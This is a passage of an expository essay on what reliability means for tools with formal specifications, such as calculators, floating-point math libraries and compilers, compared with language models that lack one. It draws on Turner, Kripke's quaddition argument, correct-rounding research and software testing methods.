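# Tools with a Specification and AI Models Without One: What "Reliable" Means for Each

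## What is a specification, and what does it let us say about a tool?

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, against which people judge whether its behaviour is correct. The makers of pocket calculators, numerical libraries (collections of ready-made mathematical routines) and compilers (programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run) all work from one. General-purpose language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take almost any request in ordinary language, and for most of those requests nobody has written down what the right output would be. This matters because we can call a tool "reliable", meaning that it seldom errs, only if we have some way to tell an error from a right answer.

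Suppose someone types "square root of 2" into a calculator, and a biologist asks a language model to "summarise what is known about this protein". What would count as a wrong answer in each case?

The square root of 2 is the positive number whose square is 2. An answer of 1.5 is wrong because 1.5 squared is 2.25. No finite decimal squares to exactly 2, so a calculator's maker also has to state how the calculator rounds. Once the maker does, every possible display is either right or wrong. If the rule is ten correctly rounded digits, for example, 1.414213563 is wrong because the last digit should be a 2.

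Some answers to the biologist are also plainly wrong, for example if the model assigns the protein to the wrong organism or cites a paper that does not exist. For other answers, there is less of a standard to judge by. It is unclear whether a result that two other laboratories failed to reproduce counts as "known", how many of several hundred papers deserve a mention, and whether the biologist cares about the protein's structure or its role in disease. Two competent reviewers would write different summaries without either making a mistake, and a summary containing only true sentences could still leave out the one result the biologist needed.

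A function, in the mathematical sense, assigns exactly one output to each input, as squaring assigns 9 to 3. A specification may name a function, or it may only restrict the acceptable outputs ("any number within 0.001 of the square root"), in which case many outputs are right. A formal specification is written in mathematics or logic, so there is a definite answer to whether an output satisfies it. An implementation is a program or device built to satisfy a specification. Verification means showing, by proof or by testing, that the implementation satisfies the specification. Validation means checking that the specification describes what people wanted.

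People in computing use the word more loosely than this. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, catalogued a range of overlapping senses and concluded that no generally agreed meaning survives close scrutiny. For questions about reliability, though, what matters most about a specification is that people hold the tool to it.

### When the tool and the standard disagree

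The same sentence can be a specification in one setting and something else in another. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, shows this with the greatest common divisor. A number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y when z divides both and no number that divides both is larger. Taken alone, this is a piece of mathematics about three numbers, and it specifies nothing. It becomes a specification when somebody decides that it shall govern a program. Turner's program follows Euclid's method: divide x by y, replace the pair with y and the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is zero. From 48 and 18 it passes to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and returns 6. The condition for its correctness is:

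*For all x, y and z: if the program, given x and y, returns z, then z is the greatest common divisor of x and y.*

(A program that runs forever meets this condition, since it never returns a wrong number. Engineers therefore usually add a demand that the program halt.)

Turner then imagines someone who finds the program on a piece of paper and doesn't know the programming language. The finder runs it on some inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition is the same as before, but it is now a theory about the program. If a run gives a result that doesn't fit the definition, the finder will revise the definition, whereas a programmer who had adopted it as a specification would correct the program.

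In earlier work, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Turner wrote that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If the artefact doesn't match its specification, the artefact is at fault. A descriptive model has no such authority, so a weather model is wrong when it disagrees with the weather. Turner's example, reproduced in an earlier edition of the encyclopedia article, is a computer that fails to meet its specification. The buyer expects a machine that meets it and would hardly accept a revised specification instead. Turner (2018), in *Varieties of Correctness*, includes among infamous software mistakes those in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, which had fatal consequences. Its maker could not have answered the deaths by rewriting the specification to permit the doses.

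Turner grants that this is an idealisation. Clients change their minds, and some specifications turn out to be too expensive or physically impossible to meet. There is also the stage before a specification exists, when analysts interview clients and draft a statement of what they want. The draft is then a theory of the clients' wishes, and if a client objects, the analysts revise it. Once the team adopts the draft as the standard for the program, a mismatch counts against the program. Validation therefore checks whether the specification matches what the clients want, while verification checks whether the program meets the specification.

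A tool can go wrong in several places, and we can illustrate them with a sorting routine. Suppose the specification requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, in ascending order, and the input is 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9.

- **The program violates the specification.** The programmer has written a routine that throws away duplicates, and it returns 1, 3, 4, 5, 9. The list is in order, but a 1 has gone missing. The remedy is to change the program.
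- **The hardware violates the program.** The code is right, but a faulty memory cell flips one binary digit of the 4 before sorting starts, which turns it into a 12. The machine prints 1, 1, 3, 5, 9, 12. Nobody will find this fault by reading the code.
- **The specification misses the intention.** Someone sorts the house numbers 2, 9 and 10, and the specification defines "ascending" as the order of text, character by character. The routine returns 10, 2, 9, exactly as the specification requires. The user wanted 2, 9, 10.

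In the hardware case, the program is the standard for judging the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a series of levels, from intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to the running machine, in which each level sets the standard for those below it. It also credits Alan Turing with distinguishing, in 1950, "errors of functioning", where the machine fails to carry out its program, from "errors of conclusion", where it carries out the program properly but still fails at the task. The house numbers are an error of conclusion.

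The remedies differ, and so do the methods that can find the fault. A proof that the sorting program satisfies its specification treats the program as a mathematical object, so it would catch the missing duplicate, but it does not cover the memory cells. A test run also involves the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, so, as Turner notes, the tester is examining the whole system and cannot settle the matter by mathematics. Only someone who knows what the list is for can notice that the house numbers are in an order nobody wanted, because neither proof nor testing against the specification would reveal it.

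### Saying what to do and saying how to check it

This vocabulary is harder to apply to language models, because their users describe tasks in a sentence or two. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, therefore distinguish two kinds of specification. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to tell whether an output accomplishes it. For a radio, the circuit diagram is the statement specification, and the expected voltages and currents at various points in the circuit are the solution specification. In ordinary software, the statement specification is a requirements document and the solution specification is a set of tests.

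Sometimes one sentence both states the task and supplies the check. "Solve x³ − x = 0" does this, because we can check an answer by putting it back into the equation. The numbers −1, 0 and 1 all pass. Substitution shows that each number offered is a solution but not that the list is complete, so "0 and 1" would pass too. Stoica and colleagues do not discuss this limit. If the task is to find every solution, the checker also needs the fact that a cubic equation has at most three.

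They put the question "Will AGI happen by 2027?" at the other end. It lacks both kinds of specification. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, so it is unclear what the question means, and there is no clear way to judge how good an answer is.

Their intermediate case is the question "What is the longest river in the world?" They count its statement specification as clear but its solution specification as ambiguous, because someone who has to ask probably does not know that "Mississippi" is wrong. They acknowledge that the clarity of a solution specification depends on the user. They assume an average user, and note that a geographer would easily reject the Mississippi. The label "ambiguous" therefore covers two different problems. With the river, a standard exists, but the asker cannot apply it without a reference book. With a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's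 style, another of their examples, there may be no standard to look up, and the user may not know what a good poem looks like before seeing it.

Clarification can remove much of the vagueness in a request. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" leaves open whether Venice is the one in Italy or California, whether Paris is the one in France or Texas, and whether the traveller is driving or flying. A follow-up question settles all of this. Similarly, a request for a Java program that counts the word "The" in a file leaves open whether "the" counts too. The user can specify whether it does, and can add a few files with known counts as tests, which give the request the solution specification it lacked.

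Such tests are usually partial, as are most specifications in everyday software. Stoica and colleagues mention conditions that require one output to be larger than another without specifying their exact relation. A partial specification can show that some outputs are wrong and still accept other wrong outputs. If the sorting specification required only ascending order, and not that the output contain the same items as the input, a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

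The protein summary ranks low on both of their scales. The biologist could raise it by specifying the organism, the length and the kind of evidence that counts, and by asking for a source for every sentence. That would make more of its errors identifiable, but choosing and weighing the findings would still require judgement.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix the function

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that, without a written standard, we cannot infer what a device is supposed to do from its behavior alone. Even if a calculator has given the right sum ten thousand times, he argued, it does not follow that it is an adding machine and that anything else it does is a mistake.

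The argument was originally about people. It comes from Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. "Quaddition" is a function that gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the person should answer 125 if they mean addition by "+" and 5 if they mean quaddition. Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but asks what fact about the person's past makes it true that "+" stood for addition. The person's past answers can't settle this, because all of them fit both functions.

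Kripke applied the argument to machines in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) reconstructs from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. In the lecture, Kripke rules out one reply after another.

No actual device returns the product of any two numbers, because its memory is bounded and some numbers are too large for it. So a device can't count as a multiplier by that standard. Saying that it embodies an ideal machine with unlimited memory doesn't settle which function it computes either. Every physical copy of an ideal machine malfunctions now and then and eventually breaks down for good, so its actual outputs fit other functions equally well. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some N and zero otherwise. N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so no output that anyone will ever see distinguishes nultiplication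 from multiplication.

To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics contains no fact about what an object is supposed to do. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. It means we can't show that the device multiplies by saying that it would give the product if it did not malfunction. A physicist could establish that a device is malfunctioning *if we consider it as an implementation of multiplication*, and that it is working perfectly if we consider it as an implementation of something else. But which to consider it as is what we are trying to settle. In the 1982 book, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kripke adds that a designer might even have meant to exploit the fact that wires melt and gears slip, in which case the same melted wire would be a breakdown for one user and correct operation for another.

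A calculator that shows 5 for 68 + 57 could be a broken adder or a working "quadder", a device meant to give 5 for that sum. Its circuits would be the same either way, but the maker's documents show which function it was meant to compute. If we instead defined a device's function by what it can actually do, nothing it did would count as a malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an app for blocking calls from call centres that starts blocking its owner's contacts. Under that definition, the app has acquired a new function and doesn't have a bug.

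The best-known reply, dispositionalism, holds that what people mean depends on what they are disposed to answer, including in cases that never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* discusses this reply as it applies to speakers. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and Simon Blackburn points out that it is in a sense disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, where no glass will ever go. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would not have to change to break there, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add unimaginably large numbers. Jared Warren restricts the reply to clear-headed people in normal conditions, whose share of wrong answers tends towards zero. Critics answer that this works only if "normal" already includes meaning addition. For machines, Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues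 that the usual definition of physical computation, slightly elaborated, withstands Kripke's criticism.

Philosophers have not settled this, but we can still compare tools in practice whichever way they settle it. Suppose the designer of an adding machine left out the carrying circuit, so that it reliably shows 28 for 19 + 19. If its stable dispositions defined its function, it would be a flawless implementation of addition without carrying. The buyer will still return it, because the buyer judges it by a standard that does not come from the machine's own behavior. Kripke's sceptic would then ask what makes the word "addition" in the manual mean addition, and a written specification does not settle that question. Engineers do not need an answer as long as they and their customers already agree on the correct sums.

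### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers used at every step of the calculation. Large models have many billions of weights, and nobody chooses them one by one.

Developers set the weights by training the model on text. The model receives passages from an enormous collection of documents and predicts each next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 for that token, and a probability of 0.01 gives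 about 4.6. The loss measures how well the model predicts existing text, so where the documents repeat a popular mistake, predicting the mistake lowers the loss.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) uses Kripke's plus and quus example to argue against the idea that patterns of past use, which are what a model learns from, could determine what a word means. One possible reply does not depend on a designer's intention. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection, and that selection gives a model's internal states functions, much as some philosophers hold that evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood. On this account, when researchers manipulated the model Claude so that it described its own physical form as the Golden Gate Bridge, it was misusing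 a state whose function is to represent the bridge. If the argument works, it supplies a standard for applying single concepts, but not for what makes a protein summary good. It also leaves open whether a language model has a specification in any fuller sense.

After training a model on text, developers usually train it further by reward. The model produces answers, each answer is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model trained to predict their ratings (a reward model), or from an automatic check such as running the code the model has written. Stoica and colleagues call a reward model "a weak form of solution specification". They observe that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained by reward to reason at length, gave its most impressive results in areas where clear task specifications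 are easier to write.

For a conventional sorting program, a programmer turns a requirements document into code, which users then run on their lists. A user of a language model instead puts both the request ("Sort the following numbers in ascending order") and the numbers in a single prompt, the text to which the model responds. No programmer writes a sorting routine that others could inspect or prove correct.

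To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick less probable tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Halving the temperature from its standard value of 1 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and doubling it changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers at ordinary settings.

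A tool can be random, as language models are, and still have a specification. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a queue with random arrivals and random service times. If four customers arrive per hour on average and the server can handle five, queueing theory predicts that the server will be busy 80 per cent of the time and that the average customer will spend an hour waiting and being served, although nobody can predict any single customer's wait. A simulation of that queue can be right or wrong, but checking it takes many runs and a confidence interval, whereas you can check a sorting routine's result by looking at the list.

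## How are calculators and numerical libraries shown to be right?

Checking a square root takes little more work than checking a sorted list. You square the answer and compare it with the number you started from, allowing for rounding. The standard that numerical libraries follow includes a rounding rule that leaves only one right answer for each square root.

### The right answer to the last digit

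Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. As Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia*, set it out, a nonzero floating-point number has the form

*(−1)^s × m × 2^(e − p + 1)*

Here s is 0 or 1 and gives the sign, m is a whole number with at most p binary digits, and e is the exponent. Single precision stores all three in 32 binary digits, with p = 24, and double precision uses 64, with p = 53.

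Between 1 and 2, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. Between 2 and 4 the gap is twice as wide, and it doubles at every further power of 2. The gap near a given value is called one unit in the last place, or ulp. Because the gap grows with the number, an error measured in ulps is roughly a relative error.

The square root of 2 is 1.41421356237..., which falls between the neighbours 1.41421354 and 1.41421366. The lower one is about 0.2 ulp away and the upper one about 0.8 ulp, so a routine that rounds to the nearest number must return 1.41421354. We can confirm this without knowing the root. The point halfway between the two neighbours is about 1.41421360, and its square is about 2.0000001, which is more than 2, so the root lies below the halfway point.

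A routine is correctly rounded if it always returns the number that the chosen rounding rule selects for the exact result. Under "round to nearest", the error never exceeds half an ulp (unit in the last place). Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Ziv*, call correct rounding the gold standard because no other number in the format is closer to the exact result and because all correctly rounded libraries return identical answers on every machine.

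IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic on nearly all modern processors, requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. It only recommends correct rounding for functions such as the exponential, logarithm and sine.

These functions are harder because no finite calculation gives their exact values. For a square root, whole-number arithmetic can determine which neighbour is nearer, as with the halfway point above. A program can only approximate eˣ, and the approximation can fall on the wrong side of a rounding boundary. Mikaitis and colleagues give an example in bfloat16, a format with only eight significant binary digits. The value of e^1.46875 is about 4.34380, just above 4.34375, which bfloat16 can represent, so rounding towards zero should give 4.34375. A program that adds up the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ... and stops at the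 eighth power gets about 4.34370, which rounds down to the next bfloat16 number, 4.3125. Adding one more term gives about 4.34379, which rounds correctly to 4.34375.

Before writing the program, its author would need to know how close the exact results can come to a rounding boundary, a problem specialists call the table maker's dilemma. *The table maker's quantum search* (2026) gives a single-precision input for which the program must compute the function to at least 45 binary digits to get 24 of them right.

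Since correct rounding of these functions is optional, library makers have adopted looser standards of their own. GNU libc is the standard C library on most Linux systems, and its test suite flags only errors larger than 9 ulp, according to the manual quoted by Mikaitis and colleagues. OpenCL, a standard for programming graphics chips and other processors, sets a limit for each function. Its half-precision exponential may be off by 2 ulp in one version of the standard and by 3 in another, so an error of 2.5 ulp violates the first version but not the second.

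### Testing every input

A single-precision number is stored in 32 binary digits, which allow 2³² patterns. The format reserves 2²⁴ of these for the infinities and for NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as the square root of −1). That leaves 4,278,190,080 finite numbers. For a function with one input, a tester can try them all and compare each output with a reference computed to more digits. At a million comparisons a second, this takes about 71 minutes.

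Zimmermann (2020), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision*, tested GNU libc and Intel's library on every possible input. He compared their results with those of GNU MPFR, a much slower library that computes to any chosen precision and guarantees correct rounding. If MPFR is right, such a test is as conclusive as a proof for that version of the library on that machine.

*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 13 libraries. The table below shows some of the largest single-precision errors, in ulps, for five of them. Newlib is common in small embedded devices, LLVM's library comes with the LLVM compiler, and CUDA runs on Nvidia's graphics processors. J₀ is one of the Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves in round objects such as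 drumheads. The last row is the logarithm of the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Function | GNU libc | Intel | Newlib | LLVM | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square root | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| exponential | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.911 | 0.500 | 1.94 |
| sine | 0.561 | 0.546 | 1.37 | 0.500 | 1.50 |
| tangent | 0.500 | 0.520 | 3.48 | 0.500 | 3.10 |
| J₀ | 9.00 | 0.678 | 6.18 million | not offered | 37.8 billion |
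| log-gamma | 0.500 | 0.510 | 7.50 million | not offered | 13.5 million |

Gladman and colleagues round every figure up, so a figure of 0.501 would mean that the library returned the wrong neighbour for at least one input. IEEE 754 requires the square root to be correctly rounded, and it is in every library that provides it. In single precision, GNU libc also correctly rounds 30 other functions, and LLVM correctly rounds every one-input function it offers.

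An entry of 0.500 does not quite prove correct rounding, because an exact result halfway between two neighbours is half an ulp from both, and only the neighbour whose last binary digit is even is correct. Gladman and colleagues therefore also compared the square roots directly with MPFR's. The table covers only rounding to nearest. AMD's hyperbolic tangent passes under that rule, but when rounding towards zero it returns 1 for an input of about 9.01. The exact value there is slightly below 1, so the correct answer is the largest representable number below 1.

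The errors in the last two rows are much larger than the others. An ordinary single-precision result equals between 8.4 million and 16.8 million ulps, so Newlib's worst J₀ is wrong by more than a third of the true value, and CUDA's by more than two thousand times the true value.

Much of this happens where a function crosses zero. The true result there is tiny, so an ulp is tiny too, and a small absolute error amounts to many ulps. The inputs that Gladman and colleagues list for double precision fit this explanation. GNU libc's worst known input for J₀ is about 2.40482556, where the function first crosses zero. The error is 451 trillion ulps, but less than 10⁻¹⁶ in absolute terms. It would not be visible on a plot of the function, but dividing by the result would give an answer wrong by 5 to 10 per cent.

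Errors like these can persist for decades, but measuring them makes clear what a repair must achieve. Zimmermann (2021), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, reported that GNU libc had cut the errors in its single-precision Bessel functions, except J₀, from millions of ulps to a few. Gladman and colleagues counted 21 correctly rounded single-precision functions in GNU libc in February 2025 and 31, including the square root, by August. The new ones came from CORE-MATH, a project led from the French research institute Inria to write correctly rounded functions for other libraries to adopt.

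### When there are too many inputs

Double precision, the usual choice in scientific computing, has 2⁶⁴ − 2⁵³ finite numbers, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, testing a function on all of them would take 584 years. Functions of two inputs are impractical to test exhaustively even in single precision, because there are up to 2⁶⁴ pairs.

Gladman and colleagues therefore search for bad inputs. They number the double-precision values with 64-bit integers and split the range in half. They try a million random inputs in each half and measure the errors. They keep the half with the larger error, split it again, and continue until the remaining range is small enough to test completely. One pass of this simple version tries roughly 140 million inputs, or about one in every 130 billion possible values. In practice, they keep the 20 most promising ranges at each step instead of one,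 run the search many times, and try each library's worst inputs on all the others.

The errors found this way are lower bounds on the worst error. Each comes with a specific input, so anyone can rerun the function and confirm it. A larger error may still exist, because the search can miss a bad input in a half it discarded after a random sample looked good. The GNU libc manual publishes a list of "known maximum errors", and Gladman and colleagues note that testers have since found larger ones.

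The search still finds mistakes that no one would dispute. In the August 2025 comparison, nearly all of LLVM's double-precision functions appeared to be correctly rounded, but its power function returned minus infinity instead of plus infinity for one pair of huge inputs. A year later, *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2026) reported that the inverse hyperbolic cosine in Musl, another C library, returns about 8.23 for an input near −2.5 million, where the function is undefined and the answer should be NaN.

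Correct rounding is also spreading in double precision. In their February 2026 update, Gladman and colleagues found that at least one library now has a correctly rounded version of every one-input function in the 1999 C standard, except the inverse tangent and the hyperbolic sine, cosine and tangent. They also reported that by August, Intel was letting programmers choose between its ordinary logarithm and a correctly rounded one. A search that covers such a small share of the inputs could not justify a guarantee of correct rounding.

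### What a proof covers

A proof can cover all the inputs because it bounds the error over whole ranges at once. For example, Lee and colleagues describe a common method for computing eˣ. It starts by writing x as a multiple of (ln 2)/4096 plus a remainder r, which is never larger than about 0.000085 in magnitude. The program then uses a table to look up the part of the answer that depends on the multiple, and it approximates eʳ by the polynomial 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6.

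The terms this polynomial leaves out add up to about r⁴/24, which is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for any r in the range, or around a hundredth of a double-precision ulp. Because this bound comes from algebra, it holds for every input, including those nobody will ever run. The program's additions and multiplications also introduce errors, but IEEE 754 limits each of them to half an ulp when the processor rounds to nearest. The proof about the exponential therefore relies on the specification of the basic operations. Adding up all the contributions gives a bound, E, on the error before the final rounding.

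The proof also needs D, the smallest distance between any exact result and a rounding boundary. This leaves out the few inputs whose exact results fall on a boundary, which the program can handle separately. If E is smaller than D, the approximation is always on the same side of the boundary as the exact value, so the final rounding is right for every input.

Finding D was the hard part. Lefèvre and Muller (2000), in *Worst Cases for Correct Rounding of the Elementary Functions in Double Precision*, spent four years searching for the inputs whose results lie closest to a boundary. Such searches can exclude a whole run of neighbouring inputs at once, because a smooth function is almost a straight line over a short run and arithmetic on that line can rule out every input in it. Brisebarre, Lauter and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats*, report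 that the hardest double-precision cases are now known for more than 30 functions, including the exponential, the logarithm and the sine.

Computing every result to the precision that the hardest case needs would be slow, so most libraries of this kind use Ziv's method. The program first computes a quick approximation with a known error bound. If every value within that bound rounds to the same number, the program returns that number. In the rare cases where they don't, it repeats the calculation with more digits.

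GNU libc's inverse hyperbolic tangent went from having a measured error to being proved correctly rounded within about a year. Gladman and colleagues found a double-precision error of 1.78 ulp in version 2.42. Version 2.43 took the function from CORE-MATH, according to Zimmermann (2026), who then published *The GNU libc atanh is Correctly Rounded*. Mikaitis and colleagues report that, for functions whose hardest cases are not yet all known, CORE-MATH's code prints an error message if it cannot round an input with certainty.

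Many routines are still checked only by testing. Lee and colleagues wrote three functions that no fast correctly rounded library had offered before, tested them on a billion random inputs, and found no rounding errors. Those tests covered at most one in every 18 billion possible inputs. The result is good evidence that errors are rare, but random testing is likely to miss the rare inputs that are hard to round.

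A proof also rests on assumptions that can be false. One is that the processor multiplies and divides as IEEE 754 requires. Intel's 1994 Pentium did not, because its division circuit gave wrong digits for certain operands. More recently, Gladman and colleagues found that four of Intel's double-precision functions are more accurate on AMD's processors than on Intel's. They suspect the cause is an instruction for approximate reciprocal square roots, which the two companies implement differently. A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, for which researchers have separate proofs.

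Brisebarre, Hanrot and colleagues (2025), in *Correctly-rounded evaluation of a function*, argue that a future standard should require correctly rounded versions of a core set of functions. Lee and colleagues expect the next version of IEEE 754 to require them. Slowness is a weaker objection than it used to be because, according to Gladman and colleagues, programmers now know how to round all single-precision and most double-precision functions correctly with very little loss of speed.

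### Accurate routines and useless answers

A calculation that uses only correctly rounded routines can still give a worthless result. In a talk on the Julia tests, Mikaitis (2025) pointed out that an expression built from correctly rounded operations is not itself correctly rounded. One example is 1 − cos x in single precision, with x = 0.0001 radians. The cosine is 0.999999995, but the nearest single-precision number is 1, so a correctly rounded cosine routine returns 1 and the subtraction gives 0 instead of 0.000000005.

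The formula causes the error here. The same quantity equals 2 sin²(x/2), and computing it that way gives 0.000000005 with the same routines and the same number of digits. A numerical analyst would spot the problem, but testing the cosine would not reveal it.

Sometimes no formula helps, because the problem itself is ill-conditioned. This means that a small change in the data makes a large change in the exact answer. Consider two equations:

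*x + y = 2*
*x + 1.0001y = 2.0001*

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. Changing the last number from 2.0001 to 2.0002, a difference of 0.005 per cent, changes the solution to x = 0, y = 2. If that number came from an instrument accurate to one part in a thousand, we can learn almost nothing about x and y from the equations, even though a program that solves them to sixteen digits will still print all sixteen.

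For a function of one variable, the condition number |x·f′(x)/f(x)| measures this sensitivity. It is roughly the factor by which a small relative error in the input grows in the output. For the tangent of 89.99 degrees, it is about 9,000. Increasing the angle to 89.995 degrees doubles the tangent from about 5,730 to 11,459. The library's specification covers only the function's value at the exact number the program passes to it, and whether that number is accurate enough for the purpose depends on the data.

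### Pocket calculators

Calculators work with decimal digits, and their makers usually promise less than correct rounding. Casio's *Calculation Ranges, Number of Digits, and Precision* lists one model with 23 digits for internal calculation and a general precision of ±1 at the tenth digit for a single calculation. Casio lists another model, the fx-570ES PLUS, with 15 internal digits and the same precision. Either model could therefore give the square root of 2 as 1.414213563 and meet its specification, although the correctly rounded ten-digit value is 1.414213562.

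Calculators hide most rounding errors by storing more digits than they display. Texas Instruments' *Accuracy Information* gives the example of 1 ÷ 3 × 3 on a calculator that stores 13 digits and displays up to ten. The calculator stores 1 ÷ 3 as 0.3333333333333, multiplies that by 3 to get 0.9999999999999, and displays 1. Casio warns, however, that errors accumulate over consecutive calculations and tend to be large near a function's singular points, such as 90 degrees for the tangent.

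In principle, a maker could test a one-input calculator function on every number a person can type in. Ten digits, two signs and exponents from −99 to 99 allow about 3.6 trillion different entries, so a simulation of the calculator that ran a billion tests a second would try them all in an hour. These tests would not cover the longer numbers that the calculator carries over from an earlier step.

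Even a flawless calculator needs a rule for reading what the user types, and makers use different rules. Casio's *Calculation Priority Sequence* ranks multiplication with an omitted sign above ordinary multiplication and division, so a calculator that follows it evaluates 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) by working out 2(1 + 2) = 6 first, and gets 1. A current Texas Instruments graphing calculator gives both kinds of multiplication the same priority, works from left to right, and gets 9.

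Texas Instruments has used both rules. Its *Implied Multiplication Versus Explicit Multiplication on TI Graphing Calculators* explains that the TI-82 and some other early models read 1/2X as 1/(2X), and that the company changed the order for the TI-83 and later families. The mathematics magazine Plus describes a well-known photograph of two Casio calculators showing different answers to 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2). It concludes that the expression is not well-defined, because many people follow each convention.

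A setting can have the same effect within one machine. On some Casio models, the user can choose how the calculator treats the key for powers of ten. With identical keystrokes, 100 ÷ 2 × 10² gives 1/2 under the default setting and 5,000 under the other. Both answers follow the manual, and testing the arithmetic would reveal no error. A user who expects the other convention will still get the wrong number unless they type brackets.

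## Does ordinary scientific software have a specification?

Square roots and sines are unusually easy to specify because mathematicians defined them long before anyone wrote a program to compute them. Much scientific software is different. A climate model, or a script that a doctoral student writes to combine the output of two other programs, rarely comes with a document that defines the right output for every input. Scientists have long published results from such partly specified programs, and other scientists have built on those results. Someone could therefore object that the contrast with language models holds only for tools like calculators and libraries, and that language models may differ from ordinary scientific software only in degree.

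The strength of this point depends on why a program is hard to check. It may be that nobody has specified what the output should be, or that the specification is exact but nobody knows the correct answer.

### Testing a program when nobody knows the answer

Testing a program means running it on an input and deciding whether the output is right. A test oracle is any means of deciding this. For a sorting routine, the oracle can be a person looking at the list. For the single-precision sine, it was the slower library that Zimmermann used as a reference. The test oracle problem is that for many programs no oracle exists, or using one would take too much work.

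The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable" in a 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She included programs that people write to find an answer they don't already have, as much scientific software is, and programs that print more output than anyone could check.

A non-testable program can still have an exact specification. Suppose a program computes more decimal digits of π than anyone has before. The definition of π determines which digits are right, but a tester who sees a 7 in the last place can't tell whether it should be a 3. The same difficulty arose with the question about the longest river.

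One partial remedy is to test the program on a special case with a known answer. The philosophers Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, describe a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. When the hinge is free to move, nobody can solve the equations of motion with pencil and paper, so a computer has to calculate the motion numerically. Locking the hinge makes it an ordinary pendulum, whose equation has a known solution. A programmer can therefore lock the hinge in the simulation and compare the output with that solution. Agreement is encouraging, but the test doesn't run the code that handles a moving hinge.

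Another remedy is to compare programs that different people wrote for the same task. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson used this method on compilers in *CSMITHEDGE*. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with different compilers or settings, and looked for programs whose results differed. When results differed, at least one had to be wrong, so the testers didn't need to know the right result. They found seven previously unknown bugs that made a compiler silently produce wrong code, and developers had fixed five of them by the time the paper appeared.

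That inference works only where the specification allows a single result. The definition of C leaves some operations undefined, including multiplying two signed whole numbers whose product is too large to store. Even-Mendoza and colleagues give the example of a program that squares x and prints a message if the square is negative. If x is a million, the square doesn't fit in 32 bits. Some compilers, run without optimisation, produce code that stores a negative number and prints the message. With optimisation, the same compilers ignore the possibility of overflow and remove the test, since a square couldn't otherwise be negative. The definition of C allows both outputs, so neither is an error.

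Testers can also check relations that must hold between a program's outputs, a method known as metamorphic testing. For example, sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x. Suppose a programmer computes the sine from the first three terms of its series, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. For x = 1 the program returns 0.8417. For π − 1, which is about 2.1416, it returns 0.8800. The two outputs should be equal apart from rounding, so at least one is wrong, and the tester has learned this without looking up the sine of anything. (The second is much the worse, because the series needs more terms for larger inputs.)

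Passing such a test proves less than failing it. A program that returned twice the sine would satisfy the relation for every x. Also checking that sin(π/2) = 1 would catch this error, but a program that returned the cube of the sine would pass both tests. Each further relation or known value excludes more wrong programs, so together they act as a partial specification.

### Nine packages, one set of data

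Comparing independent programs is expensive because somebody has to write the same software several times. The oil industry had already done that duplicate work by accident. Survey ships look for oil and gas under the seabed by sending sound into the rock and recording the echoes, and software turns the noisy recordings into a picture of the rock layers. Companies developed this software in secret from one another, but largely from the same published mathematics.

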